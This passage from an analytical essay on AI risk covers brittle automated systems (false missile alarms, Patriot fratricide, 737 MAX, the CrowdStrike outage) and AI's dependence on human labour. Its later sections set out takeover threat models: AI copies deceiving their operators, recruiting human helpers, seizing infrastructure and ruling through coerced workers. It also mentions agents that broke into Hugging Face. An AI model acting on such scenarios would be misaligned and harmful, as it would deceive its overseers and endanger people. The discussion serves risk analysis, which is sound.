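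The assistants Yudkowsky and Soares describe would therefore be much more useful if they were experts. Experts would need less explanation, but they would also be harder to deceive. A student can follow instructions without knowing what they add up to, while an experienced virologist would probably recognise a dangerous project and could report it. The system might get round this by dividing the work among several laboratories, each with a harmless-looking part, but then it would need more helpers, and somebody would have to put the parts together.

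That conflict disappears in a case of misuse. A skilled person who already wants to cause an epidemic doesn't need persuading and won't refuse. He can also handle problems in the laboratory himself, so the AI advising him doesn't need to be able to do physical work. His remaining obstacles are the safety filters on public models, the difficulty of obtaining materials, and the need for a working laboratory, all of which Hong and colleagues removed for their participants.

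## Harm through misplaced trust in a system's perception

A capable system without hands can act through networks and hired helpers. In other cases, people have already connected a system to something powerful, such as a missile launcher or the controls of an aircraft. The danger there is that the system's judgement will be wrong, in which case its brittleness causes harm instead of preventing it.

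These accidents tend to follow the same steps. The system receives an input that its designers didn't expect and gives a wrong result without indicating any uncertainty. A person or another machine then acts on that result. The harm depends on what the system controls and how many places use it. A smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is a nuisance in a kitchen, but it could ruin a library if it also turned on the sprinklers.

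A system can cause harm this way without having goals or any unusual ability, but only if people rely on it. They rely more readily on brittle systems than on weak ones, because a brittle system can work well until it meets unfamiliar conditions. For example, nobody would connect sprinklers to a fire alarm that went off every morning, but an alarm that had worked perfectly for ten years would seem safe to connect, even if it had never been exposed to smoke from a toaster.

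### Moonrise over Greenland, sunlight over Montana

On 5 October 1960, a radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack, with a certainty of 99.9%. The report went to NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) explains that the radar had picked up the rising moon. It had correctly detected something large coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared, but its designers hadn't considered the moon.

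A certainty of 99.9% can cover only the explanations that somebody has thought of, even though it sounds like a reason to act. Many modern image classifiers have a similar limitation. A program that sorts vehicles into tanks, lorries and buses typically gives each label a score, and the scores have to add up to 100%. Given a picture of a combine harvester, the program may still assign nearly all of that 100% to one of the three labels.

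The staff at NORAD recognised the alarm as false, though accounts differ on whether they were calm or close to panic. Scientists found a reliable fix within weeks.

The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Its ground radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack. That year it had added satellites that might double the warning time by detecting the hot exhaust of missiles at launch. One satellite signalled a launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in command of a warning centre south of Moscow, had to judge whether the launches were real.

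Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) reconstructed the probable cause in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, though theirs is not an official finding. The satellite, the American missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could have acted as mirrors, reflecting sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors, much as reflections from a wet road can mislead a lidar. The Soviet engineers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep background sunlight out, but near the equinox that angle let in far more. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same bases from a very different angle, which fits this explanation.

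Petrov decided the alarm was false because he thought the United States would start a nuclear war with far more than five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that he doubted the satellite technology and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual, although the radar would not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

Stanislav Petrov's judgement was good, but he was also lucky that the clouds registered as only five missiles. If they had registered as a hundred, he would have lost his best reason for doubting the warning. The authorities later investigated his conduct, and he believed they were trying to make him a scapegoat for faulty equipment. Such treatment is unlikely to encourage other officers to question a warning.

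On 9 November 1979, another false alarm almost reached an American president. NORAD reported a Soviet attack, and someone woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, he was about to call President Carter when the warning turned out to be false. People caught all of these alarms in time, but that is weaker evidence for human review than it seems, because if they had acted on one, there might have been nobody left to study the mistake.

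### Two aircraft among 41,000 flights

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, people twice acted on false alarms from Patriot, an American air defence system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as threats. On 22 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. In early April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

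Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the battery's crew had been following its rules for self-defence when it misidentified the Tornado. The equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly had failed. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the software classified objects by features such as speed, altitude and angle of descent, but its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world. A jet descending towards the battery could apparently match them. The Tornado was flying with another aircraft, which might have made a person doubt that it was a missile, but this didn't prevent the mistake.

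The crew was poorly placed to notice the error. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 objects and had less than a minute to decide. Their unit had also successfully engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before, which probably made the system seem more trustworthy. The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists crew training as a contributory factor, along with the criteria, the rules of engagement and the battery operating on its own. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the US Army admitted that for 12 years it had trained Patriot officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied.

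The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's way of operating was a poor match for the war in Iraq. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach would suit an attack by many missiles at once. In Iraq, only nine ballistic missiles threatened the areas that Patriots were defending, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

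When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that it recognises all nine missiles but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration. Over 41,000 friendly flights, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong 82% of the time.

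The Patriots' actual record was much better, as they wrongly shot at about 0.005% of flights. But of the 11 Patriot engagements the board describes, two (18%) were against allied aircraft and nine were against missiles. A commander who heard only the 0.005% figure would probably have left the system on automatic.

The board also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, with poor communications even with its own headquarters, so the crew had little information to check the screen against.

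### One faulty sensor

The Patriot crews could have refused to fire, whereas the software on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner acted first, and the pilots had to undo its errors.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position on the wing, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with a program called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS activated based on the angle of attack, roughly the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS used only one.

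The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes two crashes that followed false readings from that sensor. On 29 October 2018, MCAS pushed down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The weather was clear during the second flight and the unexpected event was a false sensor reading, so software that coped perfectly with rain would still have failed.

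The Lion Air plane had developed the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the crew to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser. They did so and landed safely, but the captain didn't mention this step in the maintenance log, so the next day's crew didn't know what had worked.

Boeing had expected pilots to correct any malfunction, although most of them didn't know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines are based on pilots responding within four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The planes were supposed to alert pilots when the two sensors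 disagreed, but on most of the fleet this alert didn't work.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote this account, which is severely critical of Boeing and the FAA. But its central point about the sensor has independent support from Indonesian investigators, who listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor among nine factors that contributed to the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

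### Recognising targets in snow

None of these systems was modern AI. Engineers wrote the rules for the Patriot and MCAS, whereas a neural network learns from examples. But a neural network could cause the same kind of accident, which required only that the system met a situation its designers had not prepared for and that someone or something acted on the result. A network may also be harder to correct. Investigators could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but a network has no such list, so engineers mostly have to find its gaps by testing. However, a network can learn to use clues that nobody wrote into a rule, such as two aircraft flying as a pair.

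Weather can increase the difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. In February 2024, Bloomberg reported on the US Army's tests of Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to find objects in images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only about 30% in snow. Snow hides the outline and colours that the software has learned to associate with a tank. Later versions may well do better, but armies seldom publish comparable figures.

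These errors matter more in drones, because the software may have to act without a person. In Ukraine, radio jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot during the last part of the flight. Developers have therefore written software that locks on to a target in the camera image and finishes the approach by itself. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army at war would find it very hard to reject such software, even if it sometimes followed the wrong vehicle.

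In drones of this kind, a person usually chooses the target, and the software only has to keep following it. That is easier than recognising a target from scratch, but fog, smoke or a drop of water on the lens can still make the software lose the target or switch to something similar nearby. The risk is greater if the drone also chooses what to attack, because in an unfamiliar scene it can then choose a wrong target that no person has seen.

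An armed drone is dangerous in weather mild enough for it to fly but bad enough to make a snow-covered tractor look like an armoured vehicle. More severe weather does protect people to some extent, because strong wind, ice or heavy rain can ground a small drone, and one that can't see anything will probably miss. A driverless car can usually stop when its software can't identify something with confidence, but a drone with a low battery and no radio link can't wait for an operator to answer. Its designers can program it to break off the attack when confidence is low, but that doesn't help if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong identification.

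Software can also choose targets from records instead of images. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza for attack. The officers said the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine every target independently. If the officers' account is right, a person approved each strike but had too little time to catch most of the errors.

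### An update with a missing value

The harm from a false judgement about one aircraft is limited to that aircraft. Software that runs on millions of machines can do much wider damage, even if it makes no judgements about the physical world. CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused such damage on 19 July 2024, when it sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that protects computers from intruders.

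CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between two parts of Falcon. One was supposed to compare 21 values with a set of patterns, but the other supplied only 20. For months this made no difference, because every test and every earlier update used a wildcard, which matches anything, as the pattern for the 21st value. The update of 19 July was the first to use a specific pattern there, so Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist. Because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

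The CrowdStrike failure is a clear example of brittleness, since the software worked well until one field changed. Machine learning was not involved, and CrowdStrike says the faulty content was separate from Falcon's AI.

CrowdStrike's update was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. But many of them belonged to large organisations such as airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, including about 7,000 by Delta Air Lines over five days. Withdrawing the update didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. Someone had to repair each one by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations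 to be back online.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. They were already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect criminal attacks, so they could see which services stopped responding. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 directly involved patient care, including access to health records, medical scans and fetal monitors. Among the hospital services whose recovery they could time, 58% were back within six hours and about 8% were out for more than two days.

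The researchers couldn't tell from the scans whether staff found another way to do their work, and they didn't measure harm to patients. They included only hospitals that used one company's records software. The outage still arguably reached wide disruption, the lowest level of serious threat, because large numbers of travellers lost their transport for days. None of the deliberate attacks on machinery quite reached that level.

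### Why people connect such systems

These systems were all dangerous only because people had connected them to something, so a judgement about a system's danger has to take account of what it is connected to. The need for a connection is not very reassuring, since people often have good reasons to make one.

Speed is one reason to rely on these systems. A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and Wright estimates that an American president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide what to do. Nobody could collect and interpret the evidence by hand in that time. The Patriots also did their main job well. They engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles, and the Defense Science Board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or loss of life among allied forces. Switching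 the system off would have saved three airmen, but many soldiers might have died as a result.

Other reasons are less respectable. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted to keep the MAX's costs down. The House committee found an internal email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA within the company agreed to the plan.

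A reviewer can catch a system's mistakes only if he has information that the system lacks and enough time and authority to act on it. Petrov had a view about how a nuclear war would start, and the pilot in the spare seat wasn't fighting the controls. The Patriot crew had only a minute and a screen that showed the software's conclusion. A reviewer in that position can do little more than approve the conclusion, even though people assume he will catch the mistakes.

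### Testing, second sensors and limits

Testing can find a fault before anyone relies on the system, but only if someone tries the right input. CrowdStrike's automated tests for the new feature used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. The company now tests every field with specific values. That works for a program with a fixed number of fields, but nobody can list every scene that a drone's camera might capture.

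Developers can also limit how far an undiscovered fault spreads. Since the outage, CrowdStrike has released this kind of update in stages, starting with a small group of machines. If, for example, the first stage had covered 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A staged release doesn't help with a fault that only a rare input triggers, though, because the fault may not show up until the software is everywhere.

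A second sensor can catch errors in the first. Suppose two sensors each raise a false alarm 1% of the time and miss a real danger 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the system acts only when both detect danger, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but missed dangers rise to almost 2%. This is a good trade when doing nothing is safe. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that MCAS now switches off if its two sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the plane can fly without it. A missile warning system that ignored every alarm reported by only one sensor could miss an attack.

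The errors also have to be independent. A second Soviet satellite beside the first would have detected the same flashes, but one viewing from a very different angle would not, since the sun can't line up with both.

The remaining protection is to limit what the system can do when it is wrong. The FAA (2022) treated MCAS's repeated commands and its degree of control over the stabiliser as safety issues separate from its reliance on a single sensor. AVweb reports that the agency required Boeing to stop MCAS from giving multiple nose-down commands and to cap how far it could push the nose down in total. Such a cap works whatever caused the error, so it can protect people even when nobody foresaw the cause.

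Such limits can make a system less useful in the situation it was built for. Wright wants the United States to take its missiles off high alert, which would give leaders more time to discover a false alarm. Supporters of high alert fear that a real attack would destroy the missiles on the ground. The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control over major decisions. That should make them less likely to shoot down another Tornado, but in a heavy missile attack they might be unable to approve shots fast enough.

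## Why a system without reliable robots still depends on people

Software can do harm through networks, hired helpers and machinery that people have already connected to it. But it depends on people to generate its electricity, cool its computers, and make and install replacement parts. Without those people, it would need another way to do this work, most of which takes physical skill.

### From a dead chip to a quartz mine

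Fix (2023) points out that keeping conquered humans as living batteries, as machines do in some science fiction, would waste energy, because people use more than they produce. He suggests that asking "what does the AI eat for breakfast?" is a better way to find out what machines would need from people.

An AI model without reliable robots depends on people to supply its electricity and chips. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The chips sit in data centres, where fans and pumps carry away the heat. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates that a GPU lasts about five to seven years.

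Suppose one of these chips fails. Tracing the replacement backwards gives at least six jobs:

1. **Fitting the new chip.** Software can detect the fault and order the part, but a technician has to open the server and swap the board.
2. **Delivering it.** A self-driving lorry could cover the motorway, but someone usually loads and unloads it.
3. **Making it.** Machines in a chip factory do most of the routine work. People repair them and know which settings each one needs.
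4. **Making the factory's machines.** Engineers assemble and install lithography machines, which use light to print circuits, from thousands of parts made by other companies.
5. **Making the silicon.** Plants refine quartz into silicon, melt it, grow it into a large crystal and slice the crystal into wafers. People maintain the furnaces and saws.
6. **Mining the quartz.** People run the quarry and mend the diggers.

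Each job also needs electricity and spare parts, so the chain has many branches. Replacing a worn bearing in a power station takes a steelworks and an iron mine, and the machines that make chips contain chips. Rain can also interrupt the chain. In September 2024, floods from Hurricane Helene stopped the mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which supply much of the very pure quartz for the crucibles that hold molten silicon. Crews cleared the roads and restored power, and mining resumed within weeks.

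If everyone died tonight, the electricity would fail before the chips did. Data centres have backup generators, but these usually have only enough fuel for days. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could run for longer, but with nobody to repair it, it would eventually break down.

Chips would be the hardest part to replace. AI Impacts notes that each stage of making the most advanced chips depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found their expertise difficult to copy.

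### When machines could carry on alone

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, has defined the point at which this dependence would end. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the machinery the systems need, such as chips, power stations, factories and robots.

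The systems would need constant repairs to keep running. To grow, they might at first make their software more efficient and fit extra copies onto the same chips, but eventually they would need more chips, and so more mines, factories and power stations.

Under Cotra's definition, whether AI is self-sufficient depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A model might be able to run a power station through robots, but it wouldn't be self-sufficient if the robots didn't exist and people still ran all the power stations. She expects companies to close that gap quickly by automating any work that AI could do.

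In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who argued that much important knowledge can't be calculated by a program, disagreed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, their exchange in the magazine Asterisk, he gives such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

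*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, a supply of spare parts, and protection from weather and animals. It gives a third, longer estimate than the others, concluding that full independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could speed it up considerably. But Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking chatbots, so they are weak evidence, and the list of technologies is more useful than the time estimate.

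### Robot minds or robot bodies

Cotra thinks poor control limits robots more than poor hardware does, as was the case with driverless cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful almost at once. Factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots that such AI could control.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives good reasons to think that crude hands can do a lot under skilled control. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have built underwater structures and performed surgery through machines. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. GPT-6 Astra's results with ordinary robot arms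 also support this view.

Lee doubts that current robot hands are good enough, since picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force. He is even more concerned about running costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger on its own.

Binder's examples don't answer this second objection because they show only that a machine can do skilled work, not that a population of machines could keep itself in working order. People maintained the industrial arms and the manipulators, and an amputee with a hook still has the rest of a human body.

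The number of working robots depends heavily on how long each one lasts. If manufacturers made 50,000 humanoids in the first year, roughly the rate of early 2026, and doubled production every year, they would have made about 100 million by the end of the eleventh year. That is the low end of the number Lee thinks would be needed to replace people. If each robot lasted only a year, about 50 million would be working at that point. If each lasted only a week and nobody repaired it, about one million would be.

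Lee accepts that quality, quantity and cost can partly make up for one another. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned other machines to have bigger knobs. But he thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more affordable robots. His example is Starship, whose delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he visited Starship six years before the debate, the robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

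Cotra and Lee would watch some of the same evidence over the next few years. Cotra wants to see graphs of how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots factories produce, and she would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stopped improving. Lee would move his earlier if humanoids quickly became numerous, cheap and easy to repair. The rapid growth in shipments in 2026 favours Cotra's view, but it is weak evidence of what it costs to keep a robot working in a mine.

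### The last one per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire a person for the rest. A machine bolted to a factory floor is usually cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, even if someone has to bring it parts. Companies could therefore automate a great deal without ever replacing all their workers.

Those people would also have to be in the right places. Lee mentions miners in Chile, workers who climb telephone poles to replace cables, and others who connect fibres in crawl spaces. Suppose that 100,000 sites each need a person for one hour a week. 2,500 people working 40 hours a week could cover them if the sites were all in one town, but it would take 100,000 people if the sites were too far apart for anyone to cover more than one.

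Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't prevent rapid growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. Using American data on what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Growth would be slower at first, and electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time. All of this assumes AI that can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost.

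Even if Binder is right about growth, the economy he describes wouldn't be self-sufficient while one task in 20 needed a person. It could be 20 times the size of today's and still stop if the people died. Rapid growth might even increase the number of human workers at first, as Binder expects.

Unwritten knowledge is another obstacle. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity, though physically able to do the work, might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know unwritten details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

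Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this kind of work before then, because automating it is profitable. She adds that future systems may learn well enough to start from textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence over the decade, as well as automation of physical work. Someone who doubts those gains has little reason to accept her ten-year timeline.

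They also disagree about how far profits will drive automation. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, can't keep up with demand, so Cotra expects great pressure to build and automate more factories. Lee replies that automation would help only if routine labour were the bottleneck, and he suspects the bottleneck is expertise. Clara Collier, who interviewed them, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where automation is less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the work of making them all at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and history together.

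Robots in general could bring large profits. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of one worker paid $30 an hour would recover its price in six weeks. This calculation leaves out repairs and electricity, and a robot that works only a week between breakdowns may never recover its price. But if robots become reliable, companies would very likely use them.

Cotra's timetable therefore depends on AI that learns new physical jobs quickly and robots that are cheap to keep working. Evidence for the first has improved a lot in 2026, but evidence for the second is still thin. Ten years looks optimistic for this route, though Lee's median of 50 years seems long for a technology that is attracting so much money.

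### Growing machines instead of building them

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra suggests that a system far more intelligent than people could direct humans and robots in laboratories to develop microscopic machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves. Bacteria reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, without mines or chip factories. If AI could run on something similar, it could bypass most of the supply chain.

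Lee doesn't rule this out. He compares robots with aircraft, which outperform birds in some ways, although nobody can build one that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Matching a hand that heals might likewise need a technology very different from steel and plastic, and he thinks developing it could take decades.

Bacteria show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone could design one to run an AI model. Developing such machines would also take physical experiments. Cotra and Lee disagree about how far superior intelligence would reduce the number of experiments, and nobody can settle this using existing systems. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently give this route a very low probability, which is one reason her forecast is much earlier than Lee's. Counts of robots might not reflect progress toward such machines.

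### Whether an AI would spare the people it needs

An intelligent system might be expected not to kill everyone if doing so would also switch off the machines. Discover's *Why I'm Not Afraid of the Singularity* argues that an AI that launched all nuclear weapons would destroy the infrastructure that powered it. *The AI Apocalypse Myth* concludes that rational AI systems would live in peace with people, who look after the plants and animals they depend on.

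A system that depended on people wouldn't necessarily treat them well. People depend on chickens and keep billions of them in cages. A system that needed workers would have a reason to keep enough of them alive and working, but no obvious reason to keep everyone else alive or leave anyone free. One reader who replied to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, an AI Impacts article about transformative AI (TAI), expected a greedy AI to keep some humans around, possibly for generations, because that would take fewer resources than any other route to independence.

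The argument also applies only to a system that plans ahead, values its own survival and correctly judges what its survival requires. AI Impacts accepts the first two limits. A system that will achieve its goal tonight loses nothing if the electricity fails tomorrow. AI Impacts adds that such a system would have less reason to seek power, but points out that some people commit murder-suicide.

Misjudgement is the more realistic problem. Another reader imagined an AI that plays at being a villain and seizes computers, communications and power supplies without thinking through the consequences. When it needs maintenance, nobody is left to help. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had misjudged how a test worked, and a more powerful system could be just as wrong about its ability to run a power station.

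AI Impacts argues that a careful system would have to practise making chips and maintaining a power grid itself before it could be confident of surviving without people. People could detect this practice much more easily than a lie about its goals. This is a useful safeguard while people still do most of the work, but it would weaken if companies automated their factories anyway, because the system could then practise as part of its normal job.

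An AI's interest in its own survival does not protect people against accidents or misuse. The radar that reported the moon as a missile attack could not consider its own survival. A person who uses AI to cause mass death may not care whether he or the AI survives. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone.

However, dependence on people limits what a system can do as well as what it might want to do. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND Corporation scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill the survivors after society had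 begun to collapse. If it had lost its electricity by then, it couldn't finish, whether or not it valued its own survival.

This limit only partly applies to one of the team's scenarios. A few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, and because the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, they would keep heating the Earth after the machines had stopped. But producing that much would be an enormous industrial project. At present, the system would need people to run the chemical plants, and it would have to hide the project's purpose from international monitors.

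### Ruling through other people's hands

A system doesn't have to kill anyone to take control. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems without bodies could overpower humanity even if each was no more intelligent than a person. He considers only whether they could do this if they worked together, not why they would want to.

Training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first model able to do any remote job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computers that trained the model could then run copies of it for a total of 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money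 and rent more computers to run more copies.

People could still try to switch off the computers, so Karnofsky expects the systems to need one or more safe headquarters. The systems could get these by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers, deceiving the company that ran them, or making a deal with a government. From there they could develop weapons, break into other computers and build factories and robots. He compares the systems to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation through the internet.

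The comparison is a good reply to the idea that software without a body must be harmless. It explains less well how the systems would win, because people on another planet would have their own farms and power stations, while Karnofsky's systems would need ours, at least until their factories and robots could replace them. His figures are also rough, and his argument depends on huge numbers of copies cooperating in secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated, but they also hindered one another.

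A blunter version of the claim is that an AI could become dictator of every country while still unable to wash dishes, because it could give orders to people who can, as human dictators do. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview introduced by Luisa Rodriguez, describes how superintelligent systems might coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

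The main reason to doubt that an AI could take over without reliable robots is that a ruler who needs millions of workers is vulnerable if they refuse to work. In March 1920, right-wing officers seized Berlin and proclaimed a new government. Millions of Germans went on strike, civil servants refused to carry out the new government's orders, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI ruler that depended on engineers to run its power stations would be vulnerable to the same tactic, and a strike there would threaten its existence as well as its authority.

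David Duvenaud, a computer scientist, told 80,000 Hours that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But being needed protects people only up to a point. The Soviet Union also needed millions of workers, yet its repressive government lasted nearly 70 years. A strike works only if enough people join at once, and a government can prevent that by reading workers' messages and punishing the first to stop work. AI would make both much easier. The workers might also rely on the same power stations as the ruler for heat and water, so shutting those stations down would cut off their own homes too.

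An AI ruler that depended on human workers could therefore do great harm and might last for years, but people would still have a way to remove it. The loss of control would become permanent only if the ruler could suppress every serious strike or replace the workers with machines. Replacing them would also remove the reason to treat them well. Binder compares a fully automated state to one that can ignore its citizens because it lives on oil revenue. That danger would exist even if humans were still in charge.

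Yamakawa notes that people might keep AI dependent on them to preserve their bargaining power. He warns that a system intended to maintain its own existence could then come into conflict with them. The plan would also be hard to carry out, because each company that automated a mine or factory would profit, while everyone would share the loss of bargaining power.

### How many people it takes

AI would become self-sufficient only after a long decline in the number of people it needs, and much of the danger could come before that number reaches zero. Cotra thinks it matters a lot whether a population of AI systems depends on a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep it running against everyone else's wishes.

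Suppose that one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would willingly work for an AI system against the rest of humanity. If the system needed a workforce of ten million, these volunteers would make up less than 0.1% of it, and the system would have to force or deceive almost all the others. If it needed only 1,000 people, 8,000 volunteers could be plenty, provided enough of them had the right skills and could reach the right places.

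A lack of skills may become less of an obstacle if AI can talk an untrained person through a repair. Distance would still be an obstacle, for the reason Lee gives. He doesn't expect a few thousand people to be enough, even with millions of robots beside them, though Cotra thinks they might be. Lee estimates that a society in which AI guides people through earpieces would need tens of millions of workers, but he says he doesn't know whether the true number is millions or hundreds of millions.

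Cotra's own estimate for today is also tens of millions, which she calls a guess. She wants a map of the whole AI supply chain, with the number of people and machines at each stage, but nobody appears to have made one. It would be difficult to decide whom to count. A technician at a chip factory clearly belongs on the map, but the farmers who feed him, the drivers who deliver the food and the doctors who treat them all may belong there too. If machines replaced the technician, the AI would also stop needing the share of that work that had supported him. The number of people it depends on could therefore fall faster than a count of automated jobs would suggest, and without the map, people might not notice.
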